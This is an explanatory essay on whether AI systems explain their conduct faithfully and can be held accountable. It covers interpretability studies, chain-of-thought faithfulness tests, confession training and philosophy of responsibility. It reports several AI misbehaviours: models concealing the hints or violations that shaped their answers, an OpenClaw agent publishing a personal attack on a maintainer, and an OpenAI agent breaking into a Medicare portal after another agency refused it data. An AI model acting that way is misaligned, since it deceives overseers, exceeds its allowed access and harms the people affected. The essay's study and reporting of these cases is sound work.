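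Both programs answered from the same record that guided their behaviour, so their explanations were faithful by design, but they were also narrow. William Clancey pointed out in 1983 that MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight but did not represent the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor treating a desperately ill child might want to know whether the danger of the infection outweighed stained teeth, but MYCIN could only show her the rule. People in the choice experiments, by contrast, often justified their choices passably but were wrong about what had caused them.

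### How a language model adds, and how it explains adding

A language model has no such list of rules for a user to consult. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each one, it does billions of calculations on the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. The system selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the numbers used in those calculations to improve the predictions, and further training favours the kinds of answers that developers want. Engineers write the training procedure, but they have to discover afterwards how the model does a sum.

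When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, one token at a time. The explanation could be just what a person would plausibly write. It could also depend on how the model reached the answer, because the calculation for each new token can use intermediate results from earlier tokens as well as the visible words. A reader can't tell which happened from the explanation alone.

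Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the size of the total, and another works out the last digit precisely. If the estimate puts the total somewhere from 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. But when a user asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

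*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account of the study, which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to find its own way to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and found another unfamiliar method. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, or coil, and appear to add by manipulating the helices, somewhat as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock.

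Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may create some of the patterns. Even so, the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its computation is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found. Claude explained its sum as an outsider would have, from general knowledge of how people add.

The explanation is an excellent justification because carrying the 1 proves that the answer is 95, which is all a shopkeeper checking a bill needs. But it would mislead an engineer trying to predict which sums the model gets wrong. Someone who carries the 1 is most likely to slip by forgetting it, while a model that combines an estimate with a last digit could be off by ten when the estimate is poor.

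### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might reveal how they reach the answer better than an explanation written afterwards would. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. A model that changed its answer on 40 questions and mentioned the hint on 10 of them would score 25%.

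*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a lack of space alone does not explain it. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a much broader test, giving 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model got every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The scores differed widely.

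| Result | Share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Lowest-scoring model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, all models | 53.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency, all models | 35.5% |

A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness score better than its size did. So as of March 2026, low faithfulness was not a fixed property of reasoning models, although even the most faithful model didn't mention some of the hints that influenced it.

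The exact percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more than by chance. A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress mention of it. The gap may also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

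Unfaithful reasoning also turns up without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it supports each answer with a different line of reasoning, something other than that reasoning probably determines the answer. Models that reason at length did better on this test, but not perfectly.

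This evidence doesn't show that people reliably report why they acted, so models are not clearly worse at it. Nobody who chose stockings mentioned their position, and the students who had learned the word pairs almost never brought them up unprompted. The comparison is rough, because a hint is part of the text the model is answering, whereas a shopper has no reason to think about where the stockings are placed.

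### Noticing a change inside

An explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show whether a model can report on its own internal state at all. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing that state directly. He recorded a model's internal activity when a prompt asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern for dust to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

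With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't start answering yes, so the patterns weren't simply making it agreeable.

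Lindsey counts a correct report as introspection only if it meets three further conditions. The report must depend on the state it describes, this dependence must run inside the model rather than through its earlier output, and the model must in some way represent the state as its own. The experiment supports the first two conditions well and the third only indirectly. His test of dependence is also more direct than Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, because he could change the state and see whether the report changed with it.

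The failures took several forms. In one trial with "ocean", the model reported no injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey also warns that even when the model names the right concept, it may be inventing other details, such as the thought feeling "intense". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up but grades noticing an injection separately from naming the concept, which is sensible because a model could do either without the other.

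One of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had produced it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. He then repeated the test after adding the pattern for bread to the model's activity just before the inserted word. This time the model accepted the word as intended, so its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. The people at Lund often accepted a choice they hadn't made, without anyone altering their earlier state. This doesn't show that models are better than people at reporting what they meant, since an odd word is easier to spot than a different face, and the effect was inconsistent across models.

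### Training a model to confess

Developers can try to train models to give more reliable explanations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, OpenAI instructs it to write a confession, a report that lists what the answer should have done and says whether it did. During training, OpenAI scores the answer on the usual mixture of qualities, while a separate model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. Admitting a violation never lowers the score for the answer. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

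In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the first three that OpenAI prints have 11, 19 and 20 words. The model then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers rather than of violations. If so, a model that broke an instruction in a third of its answers would have hidden about 13% of its violations. OpenAI says that most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* notes that confessions may stop being useful if developers use them to train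 the bad behaviour away, because such training would favour models that hide bad behaviour as well as models that behave well and confess honestly.

A confession differs from the reports in Lindsey's experiments because the model can often produce it by checking its own answer, for example by counting the words in a letter. An outsider could do the same, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard an accurate confession of this sort is not evidence of self-awareness. It is still useful, because a user who gets a letter labelled "(12)" wants to know whether the label is right and cares little whether the model found out by introspection.

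### What accuracy can and can't settle

SHRDLU and MYCIN gave faithful explanations of what they did. People and language models both fall short of that, often in similar ways, and both can do better with help or training. So if anything separates people from machines, it can't be that people know why they act and machines don't.

Accuracy is still important for some purposes. A doctor who relies on a program's explanation to judge when the program will fail needs the explanation to match how it reached its answer. Safety researchers who read a model's reasoning need it to show what caused the answer, though Young notes an argument that imperfectly faithful reasoning can still help them detect bad behaviour. The right tests for these purposes change a cause and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

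Giving a true reason for an action is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to account for one's conduct as people do. The talking thermostat explained truthfully why it had switched on, but it could not take into account the visitor's point about the open window. The stocking shopper gave a false reason, but if somebody showed her that every pair had the same knit, she could withdraw it, laugh or look for a better one.

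It doesn't follow that any justification will do. The manager who cited the missing licence gave an acceptable reason, but the applicant was still entitled to ask whether it was his actual reason. People could hardly use reasons to criticise one another if what they said was never connected to what they did. But the connection can also run from what they say to what they do later. Because the manager cited the licence, others can hold him to it, and if he hires the next applicant who lacks one, he will have to explain that too.

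## Could an artificial system be answerable for what it does?

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the talking thermostat's recordings with a language model that reads the temperature, switches the boiler and talks to anyone in the room. One January evening the heating comes on, and the visitor who had no success with the recording asks the controller why. It says that the room was at 19.4 °C. He points out that the window is open. The controller replies that it has no window sensor and hadn't known, agrees that most of the heat would go outside, and switches the boiler off until somebody shuts the window. It adds that it will still start the boiler if the room falls to 5 °C, because the pipes might freeze. The householder says that a plumber drained the pipes in December, and the controller drops the exception.

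Current language models can hold a conversation like this one, and nobody at the factory had to foresee these objections. Whether the controller's explanation reflects what actually caused its behavior is a separate question. The controller can answer questions and change its position in response to a good objection, but answerability also includes being held to what one says, and it is less clear what that would involve here. If the boiler is running at midnight with the window still open, the householder can remind the controller of what it said, and it will probably apologize fluently. It might give the same apology if somebody had shut the window at ten and it had done nothing wrong.

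### Learning a community's ways

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch would ask where the controller learned what an open window means to people. Their book *The Shape of Actions* (1998) separates actions that a machine can mimic from actions that need social understanding. People perform a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a golf swing, with much the same movements each time, or would be content to. A machine can copy the swing without understanding golf. In a *polimorphic* action, spelled with an "i" to suggest the Greek *polis*, the right movements depend on the social setting, and only somebody who understands the society can tell which movements are right. Greeting is polimorphic. If a man says "Good morning, Anne, how are you?" in the same tone every time he passes her desk, by the fourth time the words annoy her and no longer count as a greeting.

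Starting a boiler at 19.5 °C is what Collins and Kusch call a mimeomorphic action, one that can be done by repeating the same behaviour. Deciding whether to heat a room where one guest is shivering and another has opened the window to let out paint fumes is polimorphic, because the right behaviour depends on the social situation. Collins and Kusch thought that people learn polimorphic actions by living in a society, and that a machine that merely repeats behaviour can't learn them.

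Language models don't repeat behaviour in this way. Their replies vary with the setting, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins accepted that the new systems handle language remarkably well and could keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet. But he denied that such learning amounts to an upbringing. Children get a moral grounding from the people who raise them before they read anything, whereas developers try to instil values in a model after it has absorbed the text. He thought this explained why models state fabrications as fluently as facts. He also accepted that later systems might acquire the equivalent of a childhood if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

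Some of the best evidence against overstating the importance of upbringing comes from Collins himself. He had spent years talking to gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins. Talk alone had given him much of that community's understanding. But he was already an adult member of the wider society when he started, and the physicists could correct his mistakes.

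A household could correct the controller too. After a winter of remarks such as "not while the baby's asleep" and "we don't heat the hall", it might know that family's ways better than a new lodger would. It seems, then, that an artefact could gradually acquire this kind of membership. Membership would help the controller understand why someone objected to what it did. But it wouldn't be enough to bind the controller to anything, since a swindler is also a competent member of his society, and his victims complain that he didn't keep his word.

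### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He wrote this in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he argued that following even an ordinary story takes more than knowing facts. A reader has to grasp why somebody would feel ashamed, proud or foolish. Haugeland held that only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts, can care about such things.

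John Haugeland tied caring to standards in the essays collected in *Having Thought* (1998). A chess player who finds her bishop on a square it couldn't have reached has to find out what happened. If she would accept any position at all, she isn't playing chess. Likewise, a scientist whose readings contradict her theory must recheck them, repair the theory or in the end give it up.

This gives a way to examine the controller. Suppose it has said that the boiler will stay off, then detects that the boiler is running. One kind of controller produces a plausible explanation for whatever the boiler is doing. Another treats the mismatch as an error, checks the relay, warns the householder and keeps looking until it finds the fault. An engineer could build the second kind, and could test it by secretly restarting the boiler and watching how the controller responds.

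Haugeland would probably say that such a machine had only been programmed to look insistent. One could reply that people answer for many things they don't care about. A parking officer who thinks the rules are silly still has to say why he issued a fine, and he can't avoid an appeal by saying he wasn't paying attention. Someone on Haugeland's side could answer that the officer does care about something, such as his wages or reputation, and that this is why others can hold him to account. An engineer could give the controller a penalty to avoid whenever it fails to keep a commitment. But a thermostat also acts to reduce a quantity, its error, and nobody thinks it suffers from that error.

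The demand for caring therefore requires the system not to ignore its own breaches, as answerability clearly does. It also includes the idea of a life that can go well or badly. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a machine has such a life, and the parking officer's case makes it doubtful that each act of answering depends on having one. Having such a life matters more when other people want to blame the officer.

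### Being blamed

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. We have these reactions when we treat somebody as a fellow participant in a relationship and care whether he shows us goodwill. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and treat him as somebody to manage, cure or train. The householder whose controller runs the boiler all night will most likely take the objective attitude towards it, and reset it or send it back.

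In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall described what we assume about people when we blame them. If somebody is standing on your foot, you could point out that your pain is bad, which would give any passer-by a reason to help. You could also demand that he get off because it is your foot. Darwall argued that in making this demand, you assume he can recognise your authority to make it and can hold himself to it. Blaming a cliff for a rockfall makes no sense because a cliff can do neither.

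The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes several senses of "responsible", which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises. An act is *attributable* to a person when it reflects their character. A person is *answerable* when they can cite the reasons they acted on, which is a narrower sense than the one used here, and *accountable* when they can fittingly be blamed. A cruel act can be attributable to a psychopath, for example, even if he is not accountable for it because he is incapable of the regard for others that blame demands. The controller can cite reasons, so on Shoemaker's scheme it could at most be answerable without being accountable.

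People don't always observe these distinctions. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. These results don't establish that the blame was justified, since people also get angry at vending machines. But Strawson thought our practice of blaming needed no outside justification. On his view, if people came to resent and forgive machines as a settled part of living with them, there might be no further fact that made them wrong to do so, provided the machines could show goodwill or the lack of it.

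An incident from February 2026 suggests that artificial systems may be far from answerable for what they do. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model carry out long tasks on its own. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It later posted an apology and continued without pause to submit code to other projects. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sign that the agent could not learn from consequences.

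The evidence that the apology was hollow is weaker than it seems. A person who apologised for a vicious post could also keep offering code elsewhere without going back on the apology, since the wrong was the attack. A better test would be what the agent did the next time a maintainer rejected its code. Darwall's condition could be tested in the same way, by checking whether the system holds itself to a demand when nobody is there to repeat it.

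### A promise that lasts until tomorrow

An apology usually includes a promise about the future, which only someone who is still there later can keep. John Locke wrote in 1694 that "person" is a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit. A woman who shut a window on Monday can't escape a complaint on Tuesday by saying she was somebody else then.

With the controller, it is less clear who or what made the promise. Monday's promise will not affect the language model's replies on Tuesday unless other software saves the conversation and supplies it to the model again. The same model may be running ten thousand other boilers, whose owners were promised nothing about this window. In March the manufacturer may replace the model with a newer one. If the householder says "but you promised" in April, "you" could mean the model, the installation in her house or the manufacturer.

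If claims and promises are commitments, as Brandom holds, someone must be answerable for them, but that doesn't require an unbroken memory. A man with severe amnesia can keep an appointment if he writes it in a diary and always follows the diary. A bank still owes its depositors after every employee who took their money has retired. The engineer could do the same for the controller by recording its promises in a ledger that every replacement model must load and act on. Only the person to whom a promise was made could cancel it. The householder could then hold the installation to its promises however many times it was updated.

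An agent can be held to a promise only if it can't alter the record of that promise. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that shapes how they behave, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an agent can rewrite this file while running. The agent could therefore change any promise stored there.

The law gives a bank a lasting identity by making the company that emerges from a merger liable for what the earlier company owed. People could similarly create a machine agent that lasts long enough to answer for its conduct, by agreeing on what counts as the same agent and enforcing that agreement. The machine would not need to have a continuous self first.

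### Systems that give accounts

Some computer scientists have tried to work out what an accountable system would have to do. In *On “Technomethodology”* (1998), the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the ethnomethodologist Graham Button, who had helped to write *Computers, Minds and Conduct*, began with the example of copying files. A user drags a large batch of files onto a folder, and the copying fails when the progress bar reaches 40%. The folder turns out to be on another computer across a network. The user can't tell whether 40% of the files arrived, whether the machine had only read 40% of them from its own disk, or whether every file got 40% of the way.

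The folder icon looks the same whether the folder is local or remote, so it hides what the user now needs to know. Dourish and Button proposed that the system should display a simple model of how it works. For copying, the model would show a row of containers that the data passes through and the rule that moves it from each one to the next. The display must be *causally connected* to the process, so that changing either one changes the other. It should also run all the time, because even when nothing has gone wrong, somebody whose lift home is about to arrive wants to know whether the copying will finish in time.

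A heating controller built this way might have a panel that reads "Boiler off. Reason: window open, reported 19.42. Until: window shut." If the householder deleted the reason, the boiler would start. The panel would therefore show the reason that actually controlled the boiler, whereas Claude described carrying the 1 when it had done the addition another way. But the panel would show only the plan, and nobody yet knows how to display the language model's calculations behind it in a form that a householder could read or edit.

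Dourish and Button used "accountable" in Garfinkel's sense, and they warned in a footnote that it has nothing to do with being taken to task. Their proposal would improve what a machine displays, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to complain.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren (2026) observe that most research treats AI systems as things for people to monitor. They ask what a software agent would need to give accounts of its own conduct and demand them from others. They borrow a three-stage process from research on public administration, in which one party tells another what it did, the two debate it, and the party that asked passes judgment and may impose a penalty or a remedy.

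Their example is set after an invented earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a robot that is rescuing casualties, takes a longer route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery is hours late, and wounded people get worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it took that route and the rescue robot why it was in the way. She accepts both answers, then asks why the supply robot didn't request a fresh aerial map. It cites a rule that allows such requests only for missions above priority 5, and only if the map is at least a day old. The mission qualified, but the map was two hours old. The operator cuts the minimum map age to one hour for all the robots, and orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often.

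A few days later several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces this to the missed maintenance, finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and makes doing so compulsory. The operator, who had called the robots to account, now has to give an account herself. Nearly every judgment in the story leads to a better rule instead of a punishment.

The scenario is a good counterexample to the view that accountability is only about making wrongdoers suffer. Cranefield and Oren also list unsolved problems. An agent must decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. A complete log would overwhelm a human questioner, so the agent has to choose a level of detail, and it could choose one that makes it look good. Not every disappointment calls for an account. A taxi driver who estimates twenty to thirty minutes owes no explanation for taking twenty-five. Each inquiry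 also tends to add another rule.

The robots in the example comply very readily, though. The supply robot cites its rule correctly and accepts the new one without comment. It never argues that the new limit is a mistake, although an hour may be too strict and the order to postpone maintenance was a bad one. A human driver might have said so. Cranefield and Oren want a debate in which the parties can explore "what if" questions, and a robot in such a debate could have asked what would happen to the drones. That would bring it closer to the way people answer for their conduct, where the person being questioned may turn out to be right.

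Their account of motives is also thin. They expect a rational agent to avoid sanctions by prioritizing the tasks for which it is accountable. This incentive is what someone taking Strawson's objective attitude would recommend, and it is probably enough for fixing drones.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

Nguyen and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove some obstacles to accountability. They start from a standard definition, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Following the philosopher John Searle, they treat this role as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director, which nobody becomes just by knowing a lot about business. They argue that in some arrangements nobody can fill the role unless the arrangement changes.

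They collected 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. The software has hundreds of contributors and a licence that disclaims liability. For more than a week after the attack on the maintainer, nobody could identify the agent's operator, while the agent had a name, a blog and a social media account. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. For a while, people could blame only the agent, and doing so accomplished nothing.

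Most of the 20 conditions could change. For example, a company can name one person responsible for a system, and a legislature can rewrite liability rules. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the phrase "conceptually unachievable" for cases where every candidate lacks a capacity that the role requires. Their example is that AI systems can't experience punishment or remorse. In such cases, they say, governments can only shift accountability elsewhere, for instance by making people liable whether or not they were at fault.

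This is the strongest claim and the least well supported. Interviews can show what engineers and lawyers believe, but not that something is impossible for any machine. Several of the experts simply asserted that nobody can punish an AI system, and one remarked that we can't put an algorithm in jail. We can't jail a company either, and a company feels no remorse, yet courts fine companies and regulators question them. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly reply that a fine works because it hurts people who own or run the company. The question would then be whether anybody behind the machine will feel the loss, rather than what the machine itself can feel.

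The manufacturer could give each heating controller a £200 deposit and have it pay for any gas it wastes by breaking a promise. The householder would be compensated, but the money would be the manufacturer's, and if the controller lost all of it, only the manufacturer would be worse off.

Lima and colleagues raise a different worry, that the explanations a system gives after a decision, such as which fact counted most against an application, may misdirect blame. If blame is a response to somebody's reasons, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds, then a system that offers reasons will look like something to blame, and people may overlook its designers. Explanations can also shift blame to the people whom a decision affects. A bank's program may tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with more collateral, which suggests that the outcome was in her control even though she has no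 collateral to add. The controller could do the same to the householder by telling her that she would have saved £3 if she had shut the window at six.

Their argument combines findings from earlier studies, and they didn't run an experiment to test it. Kianzad and colleagues' small study of a failing washing machine suggested the opposite. Explanations may increase the blame people place on a machine in some settings and reduce it in others. Either way, the manufacturer has an interest in where the blame falls, and it also writes the explanations or trains the model that writes them.

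### An agent at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published by Infobae, an agent running on the model had the task of researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates below are in Australian time and come largely from government emails, set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

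| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, during a review of past training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency behind Medicare provides for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
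| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary committee in Sydney |

Kwon began with an apology, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had declined to come. The committee asked why the company had taken so long to tell anyone about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Kwon as saying that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers directly, he said his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical staff. He then conceded, "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting," according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised that OpenAI would in future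 notify those affected at once, even if it had only partial information. It had already told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

This exchange is a full example of answerability. Kwon gave a reason, faced an objection, withdrew the reason and accepted a commitment that the committee can quote back to him. But he hadn't opened any of the Medicare files himself. If an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal, the committee might have wanted to hear from both the employee and the company. Here it questioned the company's representative about the agent, but didn't question the agent itself.

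There were practical reasons for that. Only OpenAI could change how it trained its models. It told the committee that it now monitored them in real time and had an alarm for unauthorised internet contact. A promise from the agent would have been worth little, because nothing would have bound the next model to it.

The agent's conduct still needed explaining, and OpenAI had to reconstruct it from records. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Reconstruction leaves room for dispute. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but EFE reported that the agent had viewed some. If the agent had kept the kind of record Cranefield and Oren describe, this dispute might have been easier to settle, although the committee would have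 needed independent evidence that the record was true.

The hearing also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't sent its email. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying anyone was at their own discretion. Cranefield and Oren mention a distinction between *soft* accountability, in which an institution has to give answers, and *hard* accountability, in which others can also impose penalties or compensation. The committee got soft accountability in October, because the company had come forward. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's report, says that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported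 a crime.

The Australian government proposed stricter measures in November. It plans a regulator that could impose large penalties and require companies to report such incidents. It is also considering an offence of failure to prevent, which, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the computer to a gun, and the proposed offence would likewise put the duty entirely on whoever is in charge of it.

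The Medicare case counts against the gloomier reading of *No One to Blame*. An autonomous agent did something nobody had asked it to do, but somebody still answered for it, because a known company was running it and chose to own up. The operator of the OpenClaw agent, by contrast, could stay hidden for a week. The difference came from the people and institutions around the agents, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' own view that accountability depends on the whole arrangement.

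The case doesn't show that an agent could never answer for itself. The committee didn't need to decide that, just as a court can order a dog's owner to pay for a bite without deciding what the dog understood. Suppose an agent had a reliable record of the June run and was asked why it went on to the Medicare portal after another agency's system kept it out. It might say that it had treated the refusal as an obstacle. A senator could object that a refusal is a reason to stop. The agent could accept this and promise to stop when refused, and OpenAI could make that promise binding on every later model, with outside inspectors to check. The committee would then have had an answer that Kwon couldn't give, since he could only report on what the agent had done. It would still have wanted to hear from Kwon, much as an inquiry into a surgeon's mistake also calls the hospital.
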